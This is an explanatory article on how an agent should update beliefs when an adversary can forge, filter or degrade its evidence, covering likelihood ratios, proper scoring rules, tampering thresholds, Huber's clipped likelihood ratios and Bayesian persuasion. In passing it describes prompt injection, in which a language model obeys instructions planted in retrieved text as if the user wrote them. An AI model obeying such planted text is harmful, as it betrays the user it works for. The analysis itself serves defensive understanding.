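# How to update beliefs when an adversary controls the evidence

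## What does it mean for an adversary to control the evidence?

An agent, which may be a person, an institution or a computer program, wants accurate beliefs about some question. An adversary controls some or all of what the agent observes, and gains when the agent's beliefs are wrong. The agent has to decide how much of what it sees to believe, and the adversary has to decide what to show an agent that may be expecting a trick. This problem, which involves both statistics and game theory, is faced by newspaper readers in wartime, fraud investigators, and language models that read web pages written by strangers.

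Textbook treatments of evidence mostly leave out the adversary. An inaccurate thermometer does not get worse because somebody relies on it, so its user can measure the error once and correct for it from then on. An adversary, however, can respond to the correction. Most of the theory is about which parts of ordinary statistical reasoning still work when that can happen, and it requires only a few tools.

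### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

An agent's prior is its probability for a claim before it takes an observation into account, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. The usual rule for updating from prior to posterior is conditionalisation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states it, the new probability of a claim should equal its old probability conditional on the new evidence, where the evidence is everything the agent has just learned. By this definition, an agent that reads "the answer is yes" has learned that a certain source produced those words, not that they are true. How strongly this supports the answer being yes depends on the circumstances in which the source would have produced those words.

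The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003),

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an agent has no opinion on a yes-or-no question, so its prior odds are 1 to 1. It receives one report, "yes", from a source that, when honest, gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer that is. An honest source reports "yes" with probability 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The posterior odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8 that the answer is yes.

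People who disagree about priors can often still agree about likelihoods, because they can measure them. A clinic, for example, knows how often its test comes back positive in sick patients and in healthy ones. In the theory, an adversary controls the evidence when it at least partly chooses these likelihoods, meaning how probable each message is if the claim is true and if it is false. The ratio of 4 then depends on the adversary's choices, so the agent can no longer look it up as a fact about the source.

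Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each observation adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician Good calls this amount the observation's weight. Good had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, who measured such weights in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio). A ratio of 4 is about 6 decibans. Two agreeing reports add up to 12 decibans, or odds of 16 to 1, while two conflicting reports cancel.

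Adding up reports this way requires them to be independent, both given that the claim is true and given that it is false. Messages from a captured source are not independent, because the adversary writes all of them. An agent that treats three of these forgeries as independent reports arrives at odds of 64 to 1 for the wrong answer.

When evidence is honest, the expected weight of evidence in favour of the truth is never negative, a theorem Turing pointed out to Good in 1941. In the example, the report adds 6 decibans for the true answer four times in five and subtracts 6 the fifth time, an average gain of 3.6. This average uses the probabilities with which messages really occur, so the theorem no longer applies if an adversary has changed them and the agent keeps using the old ratio. A source that always falsifies then moves the agent 6 decibans away from the truth with every report. Good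 makes the related point that gathering free evidence is worthwhile in the agent's own expectation, but not necessarily in somebody else's.

### Scoring a belief

To say that an adversary has done damage, we need a measure of how bad a belief is. A scoring rule provides one by assigning a penalty that depends on the probability the agent stated and on what turned out to be true. Some scoring rules give the agent a reason to misstate its belief. Suppose the penalty is one minus the probability given to the true answer. An agent that believes "yes" with probability 0.8 then does best by stating 1, because raising its stated probability lowers the penalty if the answer is "yes" by as much as it raises the penalty if the answer is "no", and the agent thinks "yes" is four times as likely. Under a proper scoring rule, an agent minimises its expected penalty by stating the probability it actually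 holds, and under a strictly proper one, no other statement does as well.

The best-known example comes from Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give it as

Brier loss = (p − y)²,

where p is the probability stated for "yes" and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Equivalently, it is the square of one minus the probability given to the true answer. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Some writers sum the squares over both answers, which doubles every figure and changes nothing else.)

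It is easy to check that the rule is strictly proper. If a statement is true with probability q and the agent gives it probability p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is uncertainty that nobody can remove. The first is the extra loss from stating p when the right number was q, and it is zero only when p equals q. This loss is the same whether the agent misstated its belief or an adversary misled it about q, so the formula can also measure deception.

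Applied to the example, with q as the probability that the report is correct and p as the agent's trust in it, the formula gives three losses:

- An agent that ignores the report and stays at 0.5 loses 0.25, whatever the answer is.
- An agent that believes an honest report at 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.16.
- An agent that believes at 0.8 a report which an adversary who knows the answer always falsifies loses 0.64.

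Trusting an honest source lowers the expected loss by 0.09 compared with ignoring it, while trusting the falsifier raises it by 0.39, more than four times as much. The falsifier can do this much harm only if it knows the answer. If it saw only the honest report and reversed it, it would be wrong only 80% of the time, because the honest report is sometimes wrong, and the expected loss would be 0.52.

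### The contest as a game

In the third case the adversary is clever and the agent is naive. When both reason strategically, the natural model is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent tries to minimize its expected Brier loss, and the adversary tries to maximize it. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) models decision problems in general as zero-sum games between a decision maker and "Nature". *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) studies a version in which the second player is a quizmaster who knows the answer and picks the message.

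Suppose the adversary has captured the source in the example and always falsifies its reports. An agent that learns this should give the reported answer probability 0, which reduces its loss to zero. If the adversary responds by telling the truth, the agent should start believing the reports, and the adversary then has reason to lie again. Always lying and always telling the truth both fail the adversary, because either policy reveals the answer to an agent that knows the policy.

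A randomised strategy breaks the cycle. If the adversary tosses a coin and reports truthfully on heads and falsely on tails, the report is equally probable under both answers. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the agent can do no better than announce 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. (Always reporting "yes" would have the same effect.) No other way of forging raises the loss of an agent that stays at 0.5. This pair of strategies is an equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing only its own. Randomising doesn't help the agent. If it tossed a coin and announced complete certainty in "yes" or "no" accordingly, it would lose 0.5 on average instead of 0.25, because the squared penalty grows faster than the error.

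The agent can also reach the same answer without guessing what the adversary will do. It works out the greatest expected loss that any adversary could inflict under each rule it might follow, then picks the rule for which that loss is smallest. This is called the worst-case rule, or minimax rule. Against a captured source, a belief of 0.8 risks a loss of 0.64, a belief of 0.6 risks 0.36, and a belief of 0.5 risks 0.25, the smallest possible. Van Ommen and colleagues show that for a wide class of updating games, including those with Brier loss, the smallest loss the agent can guarantee equals the largest loss the adversary can force. When these losses are equal, worst-case strategies for the two players also form an equilibrium, and it doesn't matter who commits first.

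How seriously to take the worst case is a matter of judgement. Van Ommen and colleagues concede that senders rarely try to be as uninformative as possible, and that a newspaper is more likely to be trying to increase sales. They defend the game as a precaution for anyone who does not know how messages are chosen and does not want to make assumptions about it. Grünwald and Dawid are less enthusiastic and warn that minimax methods have their own problems. In the example, if the source was honest all along, the cautious agent has a loss of 0.25, while a trusting agent would have had a loss of 0.16. An agent can always guarantee a loss of 0.25 by keeping its prior, but it would like to know when it can do better.

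### What the adversary can do

That depends first on the adversary's powers. Writing whatever message it likes is only one of them.

Forging means sending messages that an honest source would not have sent. The adversary may forge every message, as when it has captured the source, or it may be able to replace only an occasional one. The tampering rate is the probability that the adversary replaced a given message.

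Selecting means choosing which true things the agent sees. Suppose ten honest sources have each reported on the question, and the adversary passes on only the mistaken reports, of which there will be about two. The agent could confirm with each source that the report is genuine. But if it treats the two as a fair sample, it will multiply two ratios of 4 and give the true answer a probability of about 0.06, for a Brier loss of 0.89. That is a larger loss than a single lie caused. Evidence that someone has picked for its effect is called filtered evidence, and checking that each item is genuine doesn't protect the agent against it.

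Degrading means lowering the quality of the data without steering it towards either answer, for example by adding noise, jamming a channel or blurring a photograph. If the adversary lowers the source's accuracy from 80% to 60%, an agent that knows this gives the report a probability of 0.6 and loses 0.24, which removes nearly all the benefit of listening. An agent that does not know still gives it 0.8, loses 0.28, and would have done better not to listen.

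The fourth power is to interfere with the agent's reasoning, whereas the other three only change what the agent sees. The online discussion thread *Circular belief updating* illustrates the difference with sorcerers who may be meddling with people's beliefs. A sorcerer who can affect only someone's experiences is, for purposes of analysis, rearranging a deck of cards before showing it. But a sorcerer who can interfere with the reasoning and stop an update that ought to happen has turned a perfect reasoner into an imperfect one, and there is much less theory about what an imperfect reasoner should do. One attack suggested in the thread is to make the victim forget a piece of evidence but keep the belief it led to, then show the evidence again. In the running example, this raises a belief from 0.8 to 0.94 by counting one report twice. With software that reads text, the adversary can simply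 write instructions addressed to the software. The standard case is prompt injection, in which a language model obeys text in retrieved material as if its user had written it.

### What the agent knows

The loss of 0.64 required an agent that did not know about the tamperer. A commenter in *Circular belief updating* objects that an agent will distrust everything and stay at its prior if it knows about the tamperer, and will be beaten if it doesn't. But there are many cases between these two extremes.

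At one end, the agent knows exactly which messages the adversary can tamper with, how often, and what it can replace them with. Most equilibrium results rely on this assumption. In them, both players know the rules of the game and each can work out the other's best strategy.

The agent may instead know only the chance that an adversary is present. For example, it might know that one source in ten is hostile, but not which one. If it can work out what a hostile source would send, it can still assign a probability to every message by averaging over whether the source is hostile or not. The thread's reply to the objection relies on this when it treats uncertainty about whether there is a tamperer as one more chance event in the game.

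If the agent knows neither the adversary's powers nor the chance, it has no single likelihood ratio to apply, only a set of probability distributions that might be generating the messages it receives. Grünwald and Dawid's framework fits this case because its decision maker knows that the true distribution belongs to some family but not which member it is. The worst-case rule still gives an answer, but it guarantees nothing against powers the agent didn't consider when it chose the family.

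### Wanting the agent wrong, or wanting it to believe something

The adversary described so far wants people to be wrong for its own sake. Many manipulators instead want people to hold a particular belief, whether or not it is true. For example, a company that wants customers to believe its product is safe doesn't mind if they are right.

Suppose someone who wants the agent to answer "yes" takes control of the source in the example and makes it report "yes" every time. The report is true half the time. An agent that gives it a 0.8 probability of being true loses 0.04 when it is true and 0.64 when it is false. The average loss is 0.34, slightly more than half the loss the falsifier caused. An agent that knows about the scheme ignores the report, so its loss returns to 0.25.

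An adversary who wants people to believe a particular claim can act very differently from one who wants them to be wrong. In one model from the thread, chance shuffles a deck, a sorcerer (if there is one) may rearrange it, and an observer who knows which kind of sorcerer to look for examines the cards and judges whether one exists. A sorcerer called Bright wants people to believe in him. One of his best strategies is to put the deck in perfect order, which gives the observer excellent evidence for something true, since the only other explanation is an absurd coincidence. A sorcerer called Dark has the same powers but wants people to think he does not exist, and he can do no better than leave the shuffled deck alone. A sorcerer who only wanted the observer to be wrong would have to behave like Dark, since any sign of his presence would help the observer reach the right answer.

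With an adversary like Bright, the game is no longer zero-sum, so results proved for zero-sum games may not hold. Van Ommen and colleagues identify certain sets of possible messages for which the same strategies remain worst-case optimal even when the two players have different loss functions. In general, though, an agent that assumes every manipulator wants it to be inaccurate will discard information that some of them were willing to give it.

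## Can an agent that knows about the adversary do worse than by ignoring the evidence?

On average it can't, under conditions that are sometimes hard to meet. LessWrong forum user cousin_it gave the argument in a comment on *Circular belief updating*, a thread opened in December 2013. The argument describes a game in which a Bayesian receives evidence about some question and wants a good score under a proper scoring rule. A Tamperer may change the evidence before it reaches the Bayesian. In any equilibrium, the Bayesian's expected score is at least as good as it would get by ignoring the evidence and stating its prior.

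### The proof

Write L(r, t) for the agent's expected loss when it follows rule r for turning messages into stated probabilities and the Tamperer follows policy t. The expectation uses the agent's prior. One rule open to the agent, r₀, is to state the prior whatever arrives. Its expected loss, L₀, is the same for every t, because the messages play no part in it. In an equilibrium (r\*, t\*) the agent cannot gain by switching to another rule, including r₀, so

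L(r\*, t\*) ≤ L(r₀, t\*) = L₀.

The proof uses only half of the definition of equilibrium, that the agent's rule is a best reply to what the Tamperer does. The proof doesn't depend on the Tamperer's aims or skill, so the inequality also holds against someone who wants the agent to believe a particular claim, provided the agent has correctly worked out how that person behaves.

A Tamperer who controls every message can also prevent the agent from doing better than L₀, as the captured source did by tossing a coin. The value of the zero-sum game in that case is L₀ (0.25 in the running example). If the Tamperer can change only some of the messages, the agent can often do better.

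In equilibrium, the agent's rule has to look like Bayesian updating if the scoring rule is proper. The agent's expected loss is the sum, over all messages, of the probability that the message arrives times the expected loss from what the agent then states. The agent can choose its statement for each message separately. Under a proper scoring rule, the best statement is the probability that the answer is "yes" given that the message arrived. That probability depends on the prior and on the Tamperer's policy, so the agent conditionalises with likelihoods that already include the tampering.

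### Two objections from the thread

The inequality holds for any agent that can ignore its evidence and picks its best response, however it reasons. Bayes' rule is needed only to work out what the best response is. One commenter saw no need for Bayes' rule, with some justification. If Bob knows that his opponent Mallory supplies everything he sees, he trusts none of it and never changes his mind. Someone rightly replied that this covers only the case of full control. If Mallory succeeds in changing the evidence only 10% of the time, Bob's best strategy involves some updating, and it is less obvious that Mallory can't exploit that updating.

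The other objection is that an agent unaware of the Tamperer gets fooled. The reply was that the Tamperer's existence can be modeled as a chance event with a known probability. The inequality still holds in the Bayes–Nash equilibrium of that larger game.

That is correct, but the average then includes the cases in which there is no Tamperer. When there is one, the agent may do worse than its prior would have done, and its gains in the cases without one offset the loss. cousin_it's summary, "you cannot deliberately lead a Bayesian away from the truth", is therefore too strong, because a Tamperer whom the agent considered unlikely can mislead it deliberately.

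### Good's theorem on free information

The Tamperer result is closely related to a theorem that Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024) describes the theorem in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* as showing that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

The philosopher Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. An agent can choose an act now, or perform a free experiment first and then choose. Let g(k, j) be the probability of result k times the expected utility of act j given that result. Then

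value of choosing now = maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

value of choosing after the experiment = Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j).

Choosing the best act separately for each result can't be worse than choosing one act for all of them, so the experiment never lowers the expected value. It raises the value if no single act is best for every result.

Stating a probability is one kind of act, so the theorem covers scoring rules too. For the Brier loss there is an exact formula for the benefit. An agent with prior q expects to lose q(1 − q) if it states q. If a message will move it to a posterior P, it will then expect to lose P(1 − P). Properly updated posteriors average out to the prior, so

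average of P(1 − P) = q(1 − q) − variance of P.

The expected benefit of listening is the variance of the posterior. In the running example, an honest report moves the agent from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The variance is 0.09, which is the difference between the loss from ignoring the report (0.25) and the loss from using it (0.16). Variance can't be negative, so if the agent knows the Tamperer's policy, the worst the Tamperer can do is stop the agent's beliefs from moving.

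Good's theorem assumes that the agent knows the likelihoods, which are fixed by the experiment. In the Tamperer's game an opponent chooses them, but assuming equilibrium ensures that the agent's beliefs about them are still correct.

Much of the rest of the set-up is optional. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to agents whose evidence is itself uncertain. Skyrms goes further and allows any experience that changes the agent's mind, as long as the agent regards it as a way of learning. This means that the agent's present probability for a claim, given that its future probability will be x, is also x.

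An agent can use this condition to check whether it should listen to a source. Suppose the agent learns that a captured source always lies, but knows that out of habit it will still believe the next report with probability 0.8. It will reach 0.8 for "yes" only if the source reports "yes". Because the source always lies, the agent's present probability for "yes" given that report is 0, not the 0.8 that the condition requires. The agent would do better not to hear the report.

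### What the guarantee leaves out

An agent whose average loss is no worse than the prior's can still have a large loss in a single case. Even an honest report is wrong one time in five, and an agent that believes it then loses 0.64 instead of the 0.25 it would have lost by keeping its prior.

More surprisingly, honest evidence can be expected to hurt an agent that is already nearly right. Suppose the agent starts at 0.9 for "yes" and hears one honest report. By the agent's own probabilities, the report lowers its expected loss from 0.09 to about 0.075. But if the answer is "yes", a correct report only raises the agent to 0.97, while a mistaken one lowers it to 0.69, and its expected loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.02. All of the benefit comes from the case where the answer is "no", in which the expected loss falls from 0.81 to 0.57.

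Whether this can happen depends on the scoring rule. In *More on strong open-mindedness*, Pruss (2026) calls a rule strongly open-minded if it favours accepting free information even when the agent disregards the possibility that it is wrong. The logarithmic rule, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, has this property, but the Brier rule doesn't. Under the logarithmic rule, the report in the last example lowers the expected penalty from 0.105 to 0.095 even if the answer is "yes".

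So it matters whose prior is used to compute the expectation. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people have different priors, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other's belief closer to his own prior, on average. (This is the abstract's rough statement of the result.) Someone certain that the answer is "yes" will expect the honest report to raise the agent's belief from 0.9 to about 0.917 on average. He will still expect the agent's Brier loss to get worse, because squaring gives so much weight to the occasional large error. An opponent with this view and the agent would therefore both be happy for the honest report to get through.

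The agent must also know what the adversary can do, because it can be too suspicious as well as too trusting. Pruss imagines a scientist, Dr. Smith, whom many people mistrust so much that they would believe the opposite of whatever Smith's experiments showed. Someone who wants the public to have accurate beliefs then has a reason to fund a different scientist. In the running example, an agent that wrongly thinks an honest source reverses its reports gives the reported answer a probability of 0.2. Its expected loss is 0.52, more than twice what it would be if the agent ignored the source.

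Finally, the agent must be able to ignore a message. Good's theorem has a similar presupposition, and the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) calls the theorem's unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Skyrms points out that the agent must be sure it will update correctly and then act on the result. In his counterexample, a prisoner's captor is about to insert a "mindworm" that will make the prisoner update on the denial of whatever the experiment shows. The experiment also must not affect the thing it tests. In an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms cites, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he lights it to check that it is. A message that acts directly on its reader, as an instruction to a language model may, is more like the mindworm than like evidence.

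### Information in other games

Outside zero-sum games, having more information can hurt even an agent that reasons perfectly. Suppose two people guess the colour of a card, one after the other. If they guess the same colour, they get $2 each. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player guesses the opposite of the first, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both guess correctly and get $2 each. A player can't get back to $3 by ignoring the card, because the other would still guess correctly, leaving the first with an expected $1.

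In a zero-sum game, an agent that knows about the adversary can't do worse than by ignoring the evidence. A player who receives extra information can still use any of its old strategies, and each one guarantees at least what it did before, however the opponent adapts. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* proves that more information never lowers the game's value to the player who receives it. It also proves a converse, that any way of valuing information with this property and a certain concavity property is the value function of some zero-sum game. Gossner and Mertens (2020) show in *The Value of Information in Zero-Sum Games* that two arrangements of who knows what have the same value in every zero-sum game exactly when they are equivalent as information.

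The Tamperer result is a simple case of the same principle. The agent gains access to a channel that is, in the worst case, useless. The principle also applies to the adversary, so learning more about the answer, or about the agent's other evidence, can make the adversary more dangerous but not less.

The comparison here is with ignoring the evidence, not with a better arrangement the agent might have had. Kartik and colleagues find that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, a receiver can be worse off with additional senders. Under those conditions, a sender has less reason to disclose information the more another sender is expected to reveal. Ignoring the added sender doesn't restore the information that the original sender has stopped disclosing.

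### Why opponents have nothing to say to each other

Economists call communication cheap talk when sending a message doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify the message. Cheap talk between pure opponents conveys nothing in equilibrium, and the proof for a yes-or-no question is short.

If the sender knows the answer and wants the agent to be wrong, and the agent understands this, then every message the sender uses must lead the agent to state the same probability for "yes", which can only be the prior. Suppose instead that the messages led to different probabilities. When the answer is "no", the sender would never use the message that leads to the lowest one, because another message would take the agent further from the truth. That message would therefore arrive only when the answer is "yes", so the agent would respond to it by stating 1, which can't be the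 lowest of several different probabilities.

Real opponents sometimes learn something by talking to each other. This can happen only when one of the proof's assumptions fails, for example because there is a penalty for lying, a way to check what was said, or an interest the two sides share.

### A sender with other aims

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender with its own aims who commits in advance to a disclosure rule. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and both start with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its result honestly.

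The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% who are guilty if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates 3 out of 7 innocent defendants. Half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty, so an incriminating result raises the judge's probability of guilt to 0.5, where she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when indifferent. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

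Bayesian updating allows this because it requires only that the judge's average belief equal her prior of 0.3. Her posterior is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, which averages to 0.3. The prosecutor can't shift that average, but her verdict changes at 0.5, so he can arrange for her belief to be exactly 0.5 as often as possible.

By her own standard, the judge has lost nothing. If she ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone, she would be right 70% of the time. When she uses it, all of her acquittals and half of her convictions are correct, so she is still right 70% of the time. Her beliefs become more accurate, with the expected Brier loss falling from 0.21 to 0.15, but her verdicts do not. Instead of letting every guilty defendant go free, she now convicts three-sevenths of the innocent ones. She also does worse than she would have with a perfect investigation, which the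 prosecutor could have run but had no reason to.

A pure opponent wouldn't run an investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that disclosing nothing is optimal when the sender's payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief, meaning that spreading the belief out around its average never raises the expected payoff. Someone who wants to maximise the agent's Brier loss has the payoff P(1 − P), which is concave. The payoff is also concave under other proper scoring rules because, as Pruss notes, the agent's expected score is always convex in its belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender can't do better in any other communication game than with this power of commitment, so a pure opponent can't gain from cheap talk either.

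These conclusions assume that sender and receiver share a prior. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to put more effort into a policy. If the two share a prior and the politician's expected payoff is concave in beliefs, no experiment helps her. If their priors differ, this no longer follows, for the same reason that an opponent certain of "yes" was willing to pass on an honest report.

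The prosecutor's success also depends on having to report the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow give legal duties to disclose evidence and the registration of clinical trials as real examples of this constraint. If the prosecutor could report whatever he liked, he would call every result incriminating, so the judge would learn nothing from his reports and go back to acquitting everyone.

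## How far should beliefs move when only some messages are tampered with?

Beliefs should move less than they would for an honest source, and above a certain tampering rate they shouldn't move at all. How much less depends on what the adversary can do. This section starts by assuming that the adversary can replace only randomly chosen messages, that the agent knows how often this happens but not when, and that the adversary knows the true answer.

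### A single report

Suppose the adversary replaces the report in the running example with probability 0.1, and always sends the wrong answer when it does. The report is then right only if the adversary leaves it alone and the honest source is right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The agent should therefore give the report's answer a probability of 0.72. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 0.72/0.28, or about 2.57. The expected Brier loss is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20, compared with 0.16 for an honest report and 0.25 for ignoring the report.

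These two strategies form an equilibrium. The agent states the real probability that the report is correct, which is the best it can do under a proper scoring rule. The adversary can't gain by telling the truth, because a wrong report causes a larger loss than a correct one whenever the agent gives the reported answer a probability above one half. If the adversary did tell the truth, the loss would fall to 0.16.

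Forging one report in ten removes nearly half the benefit of listening, which falls from 0.09 to about 0.048.

An agent that doesn't know about the adversary and believes the report at 0.8 loses 0.208, hardly more than the informed agent's 0.202. The unaware agent would do better to ignore the report only if the tampering rate were above 18.75%. So when tampering is rare and there is only one report, failing to allow for tampering adds very little to the loss. It matters more when reports accumulate, because the agent repeats the same error with every report.

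### When reports become worthless

If the honest source is right with probability q and the tampering rate is ε, a report is right with probability (1 − ε)q when the adversary always lies. This falls to one half, where the report carries no information, when

ε = 1 − 1/(2q).

This is the blinding threshold, which is 37.5% in the running example. The threshold is lower for less accurate sources, at about 17% for a source that is right 60% of the time, and is only 50% for a perfect source.

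Above the threshold, the adversary should lie only some of the time. At a tampering rate of 50%, constant lying would make the report right only 40% of the time, and an agent that knew this would believe the opposite of what it read. The adversary does better by telling the truth in one forgery out of five, which makes the report right exactly half the time. At a rate of 100%, it should tell the truth half the time, the same coin toss that was best for a captured source.

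Engineers have found a different threshold for networks of sensors. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) study sensors that each decide whether a signal is present and send a one-bit report to a "fusion centre", which combines the reports. An attacker has reprogrammed some of the sensors, and the centre knows what fraction but not which ones. The researchers prove that the attacker must control at least 50% of the sensors to make the reports useless to the centre, however accurate the sensors are.

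The threshold is higher because a compromised sensor has only its own reading of whether there is a signal. That reading is as noisy as everyone else's, and the worst the sensor can do is reverse it. An honest report that is right 80% of the time is right 60 percentage points more often than it is wrong. A reversed report is wrong 60 points more often than it is right, so it takes one reversed report to cancel each honest one. An adversary who knows the answer can send reports that are always wrong, a margin of 100 points, so fewer are needed. The threshold for that adversary is 37.5% forged reports, where the forged and honest reports cancel because 0.375 × 100 equals 0.625 × 60.

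The threshold that applies depends on what the adversary knows. Kailkhura and colleagues say that attackers obviously don't know the true state in practice, although assuming that they do gives a useful bound. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) calls an attacker with this knowledge the extreme case. It is reasonable to assume that someone who has hacked a radio sensor doesn't know the true state, but a person who forges a receipt usually knows whether the purchase took place.

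An adversary that reads the reports before choosing which to replace can do more damage than the one in the running example. Replacing reports at random wastes a fifth of the forgeries on reports that were already wrong. If the adversary replaces only correct reports, changing 10% of all reports lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%, and changing 30% lowers it to 50%, which is no better than chance.

| What the adversary does | Accuracy at a 10% rate | Brier loss at a 10% rate | Blinding threshold |
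|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses its own noisy reading | 74% | 0.192 | 50% |
| Knows the answer and replaces reports at random | 72% | 0.202 | 37.5% |
| Knows the answer and replaces only correct reports | 70% | 0.210 | 30% |

*Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) shows that a corrupted sensor doesn't necessarily do the most damage by always reversing its reading. The analysis covers both sensors corrupted independently and networks where the number of corrupted sensors is fixed and known.

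### Evidence of unequal strength

The reports so far have all been equally convincing, but in practice some messages are much stronger evidence than others, and an adversary will want to forge the strong ones. Because likelihood ratios multiply, one forged message with an enormous ratio can outweigh all the others. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, note that a single contaminated data point can compromise the standard test.

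The statistician Peter Huber solved this problem in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965), using a method statisticians now call clipping. The method sets an upper and a lower limit on the likelihood ratio of each observation. The agent moves any ratio outside the limits to the nearest limit, then multiplies the ratios as usual.

To see where the limits come from, suppose the source in the running example can also say how sure it is. If the answer is "yes", it reports "definitely yes" with probability 0.40, "probably yes" with 0.40, "probably no" with 0.19 and "definitely no" with 0.01. If the answer is "no", the probabilities are reversed. The source is still right 80% of the time, but "definitely yes" now has a ratio of 40 and "probably yes" only 2.1.

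Suppose the adversary can replace 10% of these reports. If the answer is "no", its best forgery is "definitely yes", so the agent receives that message with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109. If the answer is "yes", the agent receives it with probability 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. The ratio therefore falls from 40 to 3.3. "Probably yes" keeps its ratio of 2.1, because the adversary has no reason to forge it while a stronger message is available. If the tampering rate rises above about 15%, forging only "definitely yes" would push its ratio below 2.1, so the adversary forges both messages and the agent should treat them as the same.

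In general, the upper limit c is the solution to

P₁(H)/c − P₀(H) = ε/(1 − ε),

where H is the set of messages whose honest ratio is above c, and P₁(H) and P₀(H) are the probabilities that an honest source sends one of them if the claim is true and if it is false. Exchanging the two hypotheses gives the lower limit. In the original example, H contains only the report "yes", so the equation is 0.8/c − 0.2 = 1/9, and c is 2.57. This is the ratio we found by working out how often the report would be right.

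The equation also limits how far any message can move the odds. P₁(H) is at most 1 and P₀(H) is at least 0, so c can't exceed (1 − ε)/ε. At a 10% tampering rate, no single message should move the odds by more than 9 to 1. This limit applies even to a message that an honest source would send only if the claim were true, such as a confession that only the culprit could have written. If the claim is true, the agent receives that message with probability at most 0.9. If it is false, the adversary can still send it with probability 0.1. A single message can move the odds by 99 to 1 only if the agent can rely on the tampering rate being 1% or less.

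Clipping follows from ordinary updating, though it can look like a rule of thumb for dealing with outliers. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) explain in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that the clipped ratio is the exact likelihood ratio between two "least favourable" distributions. These are the message distributions that the adversary's best forgeries produce when the claim is true and when it is false. An agent that multiplies clipped ratios is therefore updating on the assumption that the adversary plays its best strategy.

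Both kinds of error are most likely under this pair of distributions, wherever the agent sets its threshold for accepting the claim, so the adversary doesn't need to know whether the agent is more worried about a false "yes" or a false "no". The pair remains the worst case for any number of messages, as long as the tampering is independent from one message to the next. The agent needs to know the tampering rate to set the limits, and Chen and colleagues point out that it can't estimate the rate from the messages if the forgeries could be anything.

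Blinding works the same way for general evidence. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the running example. An adversary who replaces messages at random can make the two hypotheses look identical if this distance is at most ε/(1 − ε), so in the example ε must again be at least 37.5%. Huber also considered a stronger adversary, who can shift the distribution of messages in any way that changes no event's probability by more than ε. This is the adversary who replaces only correct reports. The condition for a useful test against this adversary, given in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024), is that ε must be less than half the total variation distance, or less than 30% in the example.

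### Ten reports from one source

Suppose ten reports all say "yes". If the source is honest, the odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. If the adversary had an independent 10% chance of replacing each report, the odds are 2.57¹⁰ to 1, or about 12,600 to 1. The risk of tampering makes the evidence much weaker, but it is still overwhelming.

The answer is very different if there is a 10% chance that the adversary has captured the whole source. The average share of forged reports is still 10%, but either all of them are forged or none are. The adversary could send ten identical lies, but this would make the agent suspicious, because an honest source that is right 80% of the time gives ten correct reports in a row only about 11% of the time. If a captured source always sent ten identical lies, ten reports of "yes" would come from a captured source about as often as from an honest one, and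 the odds would stay close to even.

The adversary can avoid this by mimicking an honest source. When the answer is "no", it sends the mixture of reports that an honest source would send if the answer were "yes", including a few that say "no". Whatever an honest source might send, the captured one is then just as likely to send it in support of the wrong answer. If r is the likelihood ratio that the reports would have from an honest source, the agent's ratio is

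(0.9r + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1r).

As r grows, this approaches 9, the odds that the source was honest to begin with.

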